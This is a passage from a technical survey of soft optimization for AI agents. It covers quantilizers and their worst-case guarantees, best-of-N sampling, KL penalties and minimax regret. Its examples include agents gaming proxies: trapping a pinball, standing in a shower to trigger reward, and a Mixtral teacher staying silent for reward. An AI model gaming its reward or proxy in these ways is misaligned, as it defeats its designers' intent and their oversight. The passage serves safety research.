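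Demski also doubts that the hypotheses will overlap enough to keep a plan that scores well on some from scoring badly on others. They all fit the same data, so they should give familiar plans similar scores. Their scores differ on unfamiliar plans, and a hard search is likely to end up with one of those, because there are more of them and some will score very highly on most of the hypotheses. The agent could ask its overseers before acting on such a plan, but at some point further questions are no longer worth asking, and the agent then maximizes whatever mixture is left. Demski mentions the alternative of multiplying the hypotheses' scores together, each raised to the power of that hypothesis's weight. A plan that scores zero on any one hypothesis then scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. That rule no longer maximizes expected value, so it would need its own defence.

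### Opponents who respond to the policy

Demski's remaining objection is about adversarial error. A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post describes a driver who must cross ground that an enemy has mined. If the enemy can predict the driver's choice, the driver should pick a route at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

As Demski acknowledges, this is a weaker objection to Bayesian reasoning than it looks. A Bayesian driver who understands that the enemy responds to the policy would also randomize, because the danger of each route depends on how often the driver takes it. A list of possible value functions with fixed weights leaves out this dependence. Demski adds that quantilization can be understood as a defence against an imaginary opponent who responds to the policy in this way.

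### Toy models and second-level Goodhart

The AI Safety Camp team built small simulations to see how an agent with correct beliefs would behave, and what happens when the beliefs are only estimates. In one model, each action's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The agent knows this procedure but not the individual draws. Expected true value rises with the score at first and then falls back towards the prior mean, because a very high score is evidence that the action drew a large standard deviation.

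In another model, errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 most likely means a true value near 0.4 and almost no error. A score of 0.6 can't mean a true value of 0.6, so it most likely means a true value near −0.4 and an error near 1. Expected true value therefore drops sharply as the score passes 0.5, then climbs again. This pattern is called "Goodhart's rollercoaster". It can hurt soft optimizers too, because a moderately high score can be worse than either a lower or a higher one. An agent that knows the error distribution can account for this when it chooses.

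In the last model, "safe" actions have true values close to what the proxy indicates, and "unsafe" actions have true values that vary widely and bear little relation to it. An agent with correct beliefs can identify and avoid the unsafe actions. But if the agent estimates its beliefs and the estimates are unreliable for unsafe actions, the highest estimates come disproportionately from those actions, and true value declines at the top of the range of estimates.

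The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. Let v(a) be the expected value of action a under ideal beliefs, and v̂(a) the agent's estimate of it. An agent that maximizes v̂ is again maximizing a proxy, so it again tends to favour actions it overrates. If v̂ is never off by more than ε, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the agent can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best action by at most ε. Careful modelling therefore solves the problem if it makes the error small for every action. The problem remains when the error is small for familiar actions but large for a few strange ones.

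The team suspects that adding a further distribution over how wrong the beliefs might be won't help, because the estimated beliefs should already contain everything the agent knows, and the new distribution would also be an estimate. The mathematics supports this, since averaging over several belief distributions gives the same expected values as using one blended distribution, so the two levels reduce to one. Suppose the agent gives D a 95% chance of being good, but thinks it equally likely that the right figure is 80%. The blended figure is 87.5%, just under the 88% needed to choose D, so the agent switches to C. Reconsidering has improved its beliefs, but it is still maximizing an estimate. The team had not finished testing soft rules in these models, so the report offers no evidence that they would do better.

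### The charge of a wrong-way reduction

*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The term "wrong-way reduction" comes from David Chapman, whose *Wrong-way reductions* defines it as replacing a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. An example is predicting the exact score of a match in order to predict which team will win.

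Chris Smith accepts the Bayesian correction for an organization that has many past estimates and good measurements of the outcomes. In other settings, someone has to make up the prior. If asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, atheists might answer 10%, 1% or 0.001%, which are all "low" but could lead to completely different decisions. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely doesn't help, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. In his lecture slides, *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025), Ben-Haim likewise accepts that the correction works but asks where the distributions would come from.

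The main critic in the Forum discussion replied that every way of reasoning starts from unproven assumptions, and that dropping probabilities doesn't avoid the curse. Chris Smith had suggested favouring options that look good under several models, but someone who picks the option that the most models support will tend to overestimate that support, for the same reason as before. The critic also asked which parts of the advice wouldn't apply equally to someone evaluating randomly chosen projects. Smith answered that checking several models takes time and money, and is more worthwhile where the curse is likely to be severe.

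The critic is right that the difficulty of finding a prior does not refute Bayesian reasoning. This difficulty also does not favour soft optimization by default, because a soft rule requires the designers to choose a base distribution π0 and a degree of softness. Choosing these is easier than finding a prior only if the designers know more about π0 than about V. For a language model, they may well know more about π0, because they can sample from it and read the results.

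### Errors the agent cannot represent

In a 2021 post, Armstrong challenges cautious rules in general, such as maximizing the lowest value that any hypothesis gives. If there is a good reason to expect such a rule to work, he argues, the designers can build that reason into the Bayesian mixture, where the agent can weigh it against other gains. If one variable out of a trillion trillion might be slightly negative, an agent following a rule that ignores such trade-offs could give up almost everything else to prevent that.

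If a designer's reason for caution can be written as a hypothesis with a probability, the agent can include it in its model, and softness is unnecessary. Armstrong admits that this may fail in practice, since designers may be unable to program an agent to allow for their own biases in estimating their biases. They may know from experience that a certain kind of proxy fails when optimized hard, but be unable to list the failures or say how likely each one is. Softness can help when designers know that the agent's beliefs are wrong in ways the agent cannot represent.

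But that knowledge doesn't determine which soft rule to use, or even guarantee that a soft rule will help. When D is really worth −7.5 and the other scores are right, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does far better than the maximizer, as before. If instead D's score of 5 is right and the error is in C, which is really worth −10, the maximizer gets 5. The quantilizer chooses C 90% of the time and gets −8.5 on average.

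The two cases differ in how much the error matters under the base distribution, π0. People choose D 1% of the time, so its error of 12.5 adds 0.125 to the average error. They choose C 9% of the time, so its error of 12 adds 1.08. To justify a particular rule, designers therefore need to assume more than that the beliefs are wrong. They also need a premise about how large the errors can be on the options π0 makes likely, and about which patterns of error the rule must withstand on the other options.

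## Worst-case guarantees and sampling from the top fraction

Designers may not know where their proxy fails, but they may know that ordinary human behaviour, the base distribution, rarely does much harm. In 2016 Jessica Taylor showed that, under one further assumption, this knowledge is enough to identify the quantilizer as the best policy. Taylor assigned no probabilities to the proxy's possible errors and instead judged each policy by the worst errors consistent with that knowledge.

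### The robust reward problem

Carey calls this task a *robust reward problem*. Each action's true value is V(a) = U(a) + I(a), where I is the unknown implicit reward. The designers know only that the base distribution loses at most k on average:

E_π0[I] ≥ −k

Carey expects k to be small because a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still demonstrate it. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent who knows the policy then picks the most harmful I within the limit set by k. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected V after the opponent has chosen, so this is a maximin problem.

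Some such limit is necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot whose sensor shows full reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. If any reward might be false, the robot can't tell whether to distrust the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes. They prove that, under that condition, every policy's largest possible shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

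Taylor's theorem also assumes that I is never positive, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates one.

### The guarantee

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer gives to action a. Its cap of 1/q on probability ratios means that π0(a) ≥ q·Q(a). Multiplying both sides by I(a), which is zero or negative, reverses the inequality. Adding up over all actions then gives

−k ≤ E_π0[I] ≤ q·E_Q[I]

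Dividing by q gives E_Q[I] ≥ −k/q, and therefore

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

With q = 0.1 the expected hidden loss is at most 10 times k, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times k. The same reasoning applies to the probability of any particular kind of event. If people cause a certain disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000.

MIRI uses this property to answer the common objection that an agent aiming for "good enough" might build a maximizer to do its work. If people would build one with probability p, the quantilizer builds one with probability at most p/q. But *Embedded Agency* casts doubt on whether quantilizers "tile", that is, whether a quantilizer that builds a successor would make it a quantilizer too.

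Quantilizing differs from quantile maximization, which ranks each option by a quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median, and picks the highest-ranked one (Rostek, 2010, *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*).

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Suppose a policy π uses only actions that occur under π0. Let r be the largest value of π(a)/π0(a), and let a* be the action where it occurs. The opponent can set I(a*) = −k/π0(a*) and I(a) = 0 for every other action. The base distribution then loses exactly k, which the limit allows, while π loses π(a*)·k/π0(a*) = r·k. The guaranteed value of π is therefore at most E_π[U] − r·k.

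The quantilizer with q = 1/r loses at most r·k. Its expected proxy is at least as high as that of π, because it raises the highest-scoring actions to ratio r until the total probability reaches one, and no policy that keeps every ratio at or below r can score higher. So for every policy there is a quantilizer with a guarantee at least as good. If a policy uses an action that never occurs under π0, the opponent can make that action arbitrarily bad without raising the expected loss under π0, so the policy has no guarantee.

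*when to use quantilization*, also by Carey, points out that this counts against agents that maximize a mixture of proxy and imitation, since they tend to choose a single action. If there are very many possible actions, each with a tiny base probability, the ratio for the chosen action is enormous, and so is the possible loss.

### The four actions when k = 0.1

In the four-action example, people choose D 1% of the time, so a limit of k = 0.1 allows D a hidden loss of up to 10. The same limit allows C a hidden loss of up to 1.11. Each policy's worst-case value is its expected proxy minus 0.1 times its largest ratio.

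| Policy | Expected proxy | Largest ratio to base | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.53 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 1.08 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 1.30 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 11.1 | 0.89 |
| Gibbs, τ = 2 | 1.09 | 8.3 | 0.26 |
| Gibbs, τ = 1 | 2.68 | 41.6 | −1.48 |
| Always D | 5.00 | 100 | −5.00 |

The best single action, C, guarantees 0.89, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 improves on it by randomizing. This doesn't contradict the result that some single action always has the highest expected value, because here the hidden losses depend on the policy.

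The agent can find the best q by starting with the top action alone and adding the next one down as long as its proxy score is higher than the worst-case value so far. D alone has a worst-case value of −5. C scores 2, so adding it raises the value to 1.30. B scores only 1, so adding it would lower the value, and the agent should stop at q = 0.1.

The best policy depends heavily on k. The agent should always choose D when k is below 0.03, use q = 0.1 between 0.03 and 0.13, use q = 0.4 between 0.13 and 0.53, and imitate the base distribution above 0.53.

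The Gibbs policies do badly because only the largest ratio matters here. A Gibbs policy's ratio, exp(U/τ)/Z, rises with the score, so only D reaches the maximum. Keeping C's ratio below D's lowers the expected proxy score without reducing the possible loss. At τ = 1 the possible loss is 4.16, and a quantilizer with the same largest ratio has the same possible loss but an expected proxy score of 3.25 instead of 2.68. A better choice of τ barely helps, since the best guarantee of any Gibbs policy in this example is about 0.45, at τ near 7. The KL penalty is the right choice against a different opponent, whose distortions are penalized instead of being held to a fixed limit.

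### If the proxy can also underrate actions

Carey extends the theorem to implicit rewards that can be positive, up to some limit c. The quantilizer's guarantee becomes

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q

The extra term arises because hidden benefits on common actions can offset larger hidden losses on rare ones, keeping the base distribution's average loss small. Even c = 0.1 lowers the guarantee for q = 0.1 from 1.30 to 0.40, below the guarantee for imitation. The best choice is then q = 0.4, with a guarantee of 0.93. Once c exceeds 0.43, the agent should imitate.

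Suppose instead that hidden losses can't exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit. Always taking the highest-scoring action guarantees that action's score minus c, and imitation guarantees its expected proxy minus k. Carey's proof establishes that no policy can beat the larger of these two guarantees. As stated, the theorem is that no policy can beat either one, which can't be true when they differ. In the example, always choosing D guarantees 5 − c and imitation guarantees 0.43, so the agent should maximize if c is below 4.57 and imitate otherwise. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees only 2.3 − c, because the opponent can put the full loss on both C and D and offset it with a benefit on A.

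If hidden rewards are unbounded in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other policy must use some action more often than people do and another less often. For example, the opponent can give A a hidden reward of +167 and C one of −1,111, which cancel out on average under π0. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 never chooses A and chooses C 90% of the time, so it loses 1,000 on average.

Carey considers this the right model for a fully general, autonomous agent, because ordinary actions can have enormous and complicated later effects. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For narrower tasks, Carey lists four conditions that would have to hold. Doing slightly better than a human must be good enough, people must express everything important in either the proxy or their behaviour,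 the agent must not make large unseen benefits rarer, and the proxy must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. These conditions exclude many of the tasks for which someone would want a very capable agent.

### A limit on the number of faults

Everitt and colleagues derive a similar rule from a limit on how many states are faulty, without any limit on average loss. True and observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most m of N states show a false reward. The agent explores, draws a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They assume that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that high rewards are common, so at least (1 − δ)N states qualify. At most m of those are false, which makes the expected true reward at least

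δ·(1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of states are faulty, the guarantee is about 0.94.

They concede that randomizing would achieve nothing if the faults were scattered at random. They compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs and slow on a few. Programmers shuffle the input first because they can't assume that the bad orderings will be rare in practice. Likewise, in the boat race the false reward was exactly where the agent would go, which would be unlikely if faults were random. A search for high scores will find the faults that produce them, which is a good reason to plan for an opponent even when nobody is trying to exploit the proxy.

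They also give a case in which a soft-max policy, which favours high-scoring actions but keeps some randomness, fails badly. One action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and many others lead to a faulty state whose observed reward is 1 but whose true reward is 0. The soft-max policy ends up in the faulty state almost every time, while the quantilizer picks each state half the time. But the soft-max policy randomizes over actions, while the quantilizer randomizes over states. A soft-max over the two states would also split its choices almost evenly, so the failure is due more to the choice of base distribution than to the soft-max rule.

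### Carey's experiments

In a 2019 workshop paper, Carey tested quantilizers on three modified video-game and simulation tasks. The quantilizers were small neural networks trained to copy the top fraction of human demonstrations, as ranked by the proxy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True value | What the proxy optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
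| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The paper's text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizers beat the proxy optimizer on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, despite the claim in the abstract that they outperform the baselines.

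Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's premise, since its hidden reward is never positive. The poor result doesn't refute the theorem, because the networks only approximated a quantilizer. One per cent of 380 demonstrations is about four games, which is very little to learn from. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not reliably raise even the proxy score. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about quantilization itself, but they do show that copying a small selected sample can reduce performance by more than the selection improves it.

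### Sampling from a language model

A language model makes the base distribution much easier to sample. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggest drawing N answers from a model that has only learned to predict text, then choosing at random among the best few. They also suggest taking the single best answer, which is called best-of-N.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, and the expected hidden loss is at most N·k. In the four-action example, best-of-10 has an expected proxy of 1.93 and a worst-case value of 0.98. This worst-case value is below the quantilizer's 1.30 at q = 0.1, but more than twice what imitation guarantees.

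*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of more pessimistic ways to choose among samples, shows that if true rewards are normally distributed, even choosing the best of N samples by true reward gains at most √(2·log N) standard deviations on average. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises the expected gain from 1.54 to about 2.51 standard deviations, while the limit on hidden loss rises tenfold. With rewards like these, a cautious designer has little reason to choose a very small q.

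Opinions differ on how practical the method is. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion on the research group Forethought's newsletter, a writer who proposes risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. One of the commenters who proposed sampling thinks a quantilizer would be easy to build but would perform too poorly to be useful. These views are compatible because the difficulty depends on q. Sampling is easy at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.000001 each decision takes around a million draws, so the designers would have to train a model to produce such answers directly.

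### Where k comes from

The guarantee depends on the value of k, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate it. Rare, severe losses are the hardest to measure. Someone who watches 100 decisions drawn from π0 has a 37% chance of never seeing D, and so learning nothing about its hidden loss. If the designers estimate k at 0.02, they will let the agent choose D every time, believing that the worst case is 3. If k is really 0.1, the worst case is −5.

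The same work warns that lowering q is tempting. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected proxy from 2.30 to 5.00, and operators who watch only the proxy will see steady improvement until the hidden loss appears.

The base distribution can also change once people know how it will be used. In the school example, an administrator could hire at random from the teachers whose students score above some threshold. Carey notes in the comments on the post that this works only if the amount of false performance among the teachers is limited. If every teacher exploits the test as much as they can, there may be no such limit.

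### A learned base distribution

Designers usually have only a model of trusted behaviour. The guarantee then applies to the model, and k must be the model's expected hidden loss. If people never choose D but a model of them chooses it 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose it 10% of the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, argues that careful learners will make this kind of error. An open-minded learner can't rule out unfamiliar behaviour in new situations, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. An optimizer can then seek out the behaviour that the learner hasn't ruled out.

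They tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, under a limit on total KL divergence. The agent played a teacher in a chat and got more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a limit of 20, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, it did so less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the agent's 85% of the time at a limit of 10 and 89% at a limit of 20.

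The same problem could affect a quantilizer, although this experiment did not test one. A KL divergence of 10 is enough to make something about 22,000 times as likely, and a quantilizer over whole conversations with q = 1/22,000 has a KL divergence of at most 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably diverged more from real people than from the model of them.

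Their remedy is a model that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it. The remaining probability goes to requesting help. With high probability, the model never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a quantilizer's cap relative to the model would also hold relative to the demonstrator. But they knew of no practical way to build such a model.

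### Repeated decisions and single draws

The cap applies to whatever the agent quantilizes over, and many small choices can add up to something that people would almost never do. Suppose a trading agent decides each day whether to buy or sell, and people do each half the time. With q = 0.5 and a proxy that favours buying, the agent buys every day. No daily choice is more than twice as likely as before, but the chance of 20 purchases in a row, which might be enough to corner a market, rises from about one in a million to a certainty.

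If the harm is the sum of separate daily harms, it at most doubles. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a similar assumption, that the hidden cost is a penalty added to the reward at each step. The best policy then depends only on the current state and can be computed in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption excludes harm that comes only from a combination of steps, as in the trading example. An agent can guard against such combinations by quantilizing over whole plans, but then a q that would be mild for a single decision keeps the agent very close to imitation over a long sequence.

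The guarantee also covers only the average outcome. In the worst case for the quantilizer with q = 0.1, the agent gets 2 from C nine times out of ten and −5 from D otherwise, which averages 1.30. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. In this example, a tenth of the apples would be rotten. Over ten independent decisions, the chance of choosing D at least once is 65%, so an acceptable average would offer little reassurance if D's loss were irreversible.

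## Minimax regret and hedging between trust and distrust

The quantilizer's guarantee is based on maximin, which ranks policies only by their worst outcomes. A cautious agent may give up a lot of reward if the proxy was right, and maximin ignores that loss. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a criterion that takes it into account.

Suppose the agent has a set of hypotheses about the true value V. An action's *regret* under a hypothesis is how far its value falls short of the best available action's value under that hypothesis. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest expected regret across the hypotheses is smallest. Like maximin, it needs no probabilities for the hypotheses. The two rules agree only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out.

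Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why infrastructure planners often prefer minimax regret. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, maximin picks whichever does least badly there, even if the difference is tiny and that option does much worse in every other scenario. When the options differ little in the disaster scenario, their regrets there are small and hardly affect a minimax regret choice. Anderson and Zachary also simulated choices among three options with random costs between 0 and 1 in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 when minimizing the worst cost and 0.329 with minimax regret. Minimizing expected cost gives the lowest possible average, 0.325.

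### Hedging between C and D

In the four-action example, suppose D is worth 5 if its score is genuine and −5 if it is counterfeit, while C is worth 2 either way.

| Policy | Value if genuine | Value if counterfeit | Regret if genuine | Regret if counterfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always D | 5 | −5 | 0 | 7 |
| D with probability 0.3, otherwise C | 2.9 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

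An agent that chooses D with probability p and C otherwise has an expected payoff of 2 − 7p if D is counterfeit. This is highest at p = 0, so maximin always chooses C. The agent's expected regret is 3(1 − p) if D is genuine and 7p if it is counterfeit. The first falls and the second rises as p increases, so the maximum regret is lowest where they are equal. Setting 3 − 3p = 7p gives p = 0.3 and a maximum regret of 2.1, compared with 3 for C alone and 7 for D alone.

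Randomizing between C and D strictly lowers the maximum regret because each action is a mistake under a different hypothesis. Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent takes the wrong action only part of the time. If the hypotheses have fixed probabilities, randomizing has no advantage, since one of the two actions is at least as good as the mixture.

Hedging also lowers the worst-case value, here from 2 to −0.1. The trade-off is more favourable in an example from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), where a seller must order stock before knowing demand. Switching from maximizing worst-case profit to minimizing worst-case regret reduces the seller's largest regret by much more than it reduces the worst-case profit.

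In general, if D might beat C by g or fall short of it by l, the best probability p of choosing D is g/(g + l), which falls as the possible loss grows and rises with the possible gain. If D might be worth 1,000 instead of 5, the agent should choose it 99.3% of the time, even though it could be counterfeit. Minimax regret is therefore soft only for some sets of hypotheses, and designers have to limit the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without a limit on the possible rewards, every policy's largest regret can be infinite.

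Only the two extreme hypotheses matter here. Adding a hypothesis under which D is worth 0 would leave p at 0.3. Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this and conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The base distribution does not affect p, so the agent would choose D just as often if people chose it half the time.

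### Evidence about the proxy

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead an agent to ignore evidence. Suppose a test of D is right 90% of the time under either hypothesis. An agent that chooses D whenever the result is favourable will average less than 2 if D is counterfeit, because the test is sometimes wrong. Maximin therefore picks C whatever the result. The minimax-regret policy chooses D 88% of the time after a favourable result and never after an unfavourable one, which cuts the maximum regret from 2.1 to 0.62.

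*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) contains a theorem in which the maximin criterion makes it optimal to keep the status quo over a new medical or social treatment, regardless of the data. Theorists disagree about whether minimax regret can in principle be equally pessimistic, but the paper cites several results in which minimax regret leads to sensible use of data.

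### Repeated choices and exponential weights

Regret is defined differently when an agent chooses repeatedly. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of N options, and an opponent gives every option a payoff between 0 and 1 without knowing which one the agent will pick. The agent's regret is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the agent's expected total. The agent needs to randomize, because otherwise the opponent could predict its choice and give that option 0 and every other option 1 in every round.

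The *exponential-weights* rule, also called Hedge, gives each option a weight of exp(η·G), where G is the option's total payoff so far and η is a positive learning rate. The agent chooses options in proportion to their weights. Its regret is at most

log N/η + ηT/8

The proof bounds the sum of the weights from above and below. The sum starts at N, and each round multiplies it by the average of exp(η·payoff) under the agent's current policy. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, the logarithm of that average is at most η times the agent's expected payoff plus η²/8. After T rounds, the logarithm of the sum is at most log N + η·G_agent + η²T/8. It is also at least η·G_best, because the sum includes the best option's weight. Combining the two limits and dividing by η gives the bound. A simpler inequality in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection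 under Uncertainty* (2025) gives ηT/2 instead of ηT/8 for the second term.

To find the best η, set the derivative of the bound to zero, which gives log N/η² = T/8 and so

η = √(8·log N/T)

The bound is then √(T·log N/2). With four options and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.105 and the regret is at most 26.3, or 0.026 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, the regret is at most 0.0026 per round.

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states the rule with arbitrary starting weights. If these are the base probabilities π0(a), the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to π0(a)·exp(η·G(a)), which is the Gibbs policy with the total payoff G(a) as the score and τ = 1/η. If the score is instead the average payoff after t rounds, the penalty strength is 1/(ηt), so the agent becomes less soft as evidence accumulates. A KL penalty with constant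 τ on a fixed proxy does not weaken in this way.

The bound requires the agent to see every option's payoff after each round, but a hidden true value is never revealed. If the agent uses the proxy instead, the bound limits only its regret in proxy score. Suppose the agent starts from π0, divides the four scores by 5 to fit the range, and uses η = 0.105. After 100 rounds it chooses D about 98% of the time, whether or not D is genuine. If D is counterfeit, the agent keeps losing nearly 7 per round compared with C. The assistant in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) can achieve low regret without knowing a person's preferences because it receives the true reward after each round, which an agent with only a proxy does not.

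### When an unchosen option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the agent never picks can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose the agent discovers an action E, worth 10 if the high scores are genuine and −20 if they are counterfeit.

| Action | Value if genuine | Value if counterfeit | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
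| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 5 | −5 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 10 | −20 | – | 22 |

If the agent must pick a single action, it switches from C to D when E becomes available. If it can randomize, the probability of D rises from 0.3 to 0.8, though the agent never chooses E. These changes occur even though the agent has learned nothing new about C or D. They violate the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a condition that both maximin and expected value satisfy.

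This property is awkward for an agent with a doubtful proxy, because a wider search will tend to find actions like E, with higher scores and greater risks, and each one can make the agent less cautious about D. Minimax regret can also be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary prove that anyone who can add a suitable option can make it select any existing option that is strictly best in some scenario. They consider this a practical concern because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret when choosing network projects each year.

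A regret guarantee can fail for the same reason. Choosing D with probability 0.3 limits regret to 2.1 when C and D are the only options, but regret can reach 7.1 once E is available. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) tries to learn people's utilities directly because a regret bound for one set of policies does not generally carry over to another.

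Defenders reply that the violation is limited. Under the axioms in Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), an unchosen option can matter only if it would be strictly best under some hypothesis. An option worse than D in every case therefore cannot make D look better, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes. E matters because it changes what the agent could have achieved if the scores are genuine. Stoye treats violations of independence as a sign that the decision maker perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that no single set of probabilities captures. Charles Manski goes further in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), arguing that independence is not a virtue in itself. He adds that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other choice is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

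These replies show that the rule is coherent, but they give little help with a proxy. The options a search finds would often be best if the proxy were right. Ruling out dominated options doesn't narrow the choice much either, because C, D and every mixture of them are undominated. The rule is also hard to repair. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. So designers who want to keep independence must supply the probabilities they hoped to avoid.

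### Training agents to avoid large regrets

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training reward is correct, a problem called *goal misgeneralization*. If a mouse always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze, it may learn to go to the corner and keep going there after the cheese has moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes, with training in which an adversary seeks out the mazes where the agent's regret is largest.

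Their theory explains why the adversary should help. If only 1% of training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, and rewards run from 0 to 1, ignoring those mazes lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Imperfect training may never correct such a small loss. The adversary can concentrate training on those mazes. Because the agent sees which maze it is in, some policy has zero regret in every maze. The minimax regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze.

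They tested this in three simulated tasks. To learn the right goal, ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to distinguish it from the wrong one in two tasks, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced adversary, when given the exact best achievable reward, worked in all three tasks even when only 0.001% of mazes distinguished the two goals. When it had to estimate the best reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates miss difficult mazes, and they proposed a better estimate. For language-model agents, *SPADE* (2026) estimates regret by comparing an agent's performance with and without a hint.

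This method addresses a different problem from the choice between C and D. It assumes that designers have a reliable true reward in the rare mazes, and it produces an agent that pursues that reward harder. The agent can reach zero regret, so it does not need to hedge. There is also less need to hedge if the uncertainty is resolved just before the agent acts. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes preparing several policies in advance and picking one when the facts are known. Adding a second policy consistently reduced regret the most, often to near zero. With C and D, two prepared policies would eliminate regret.

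### Hedging against errors in a reward model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations, but many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so the agent can't tell which is the true one. *PAGAR* (2023) hedges against this uncertainty by training an imitator to minimize its largest regret over a set of such rewards.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to reward models. The hypotheses are all the rewards that can be produced by changing the scores of the possible responses by a total of at most δ. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives each response except the top one a probability of (U − t)/δ if its score U is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the remaining probability. As δ grows, t falls and more responses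 get some probability.

For the four actions, the minimax-regret policy stays much closer to maximization than the maximin policy for the same set of rewards:

| Budget δ | Minimax regret (A, B, C, D) | Maximin (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.13, 0.88 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 10 | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.25 each |
| 20 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.25 each |

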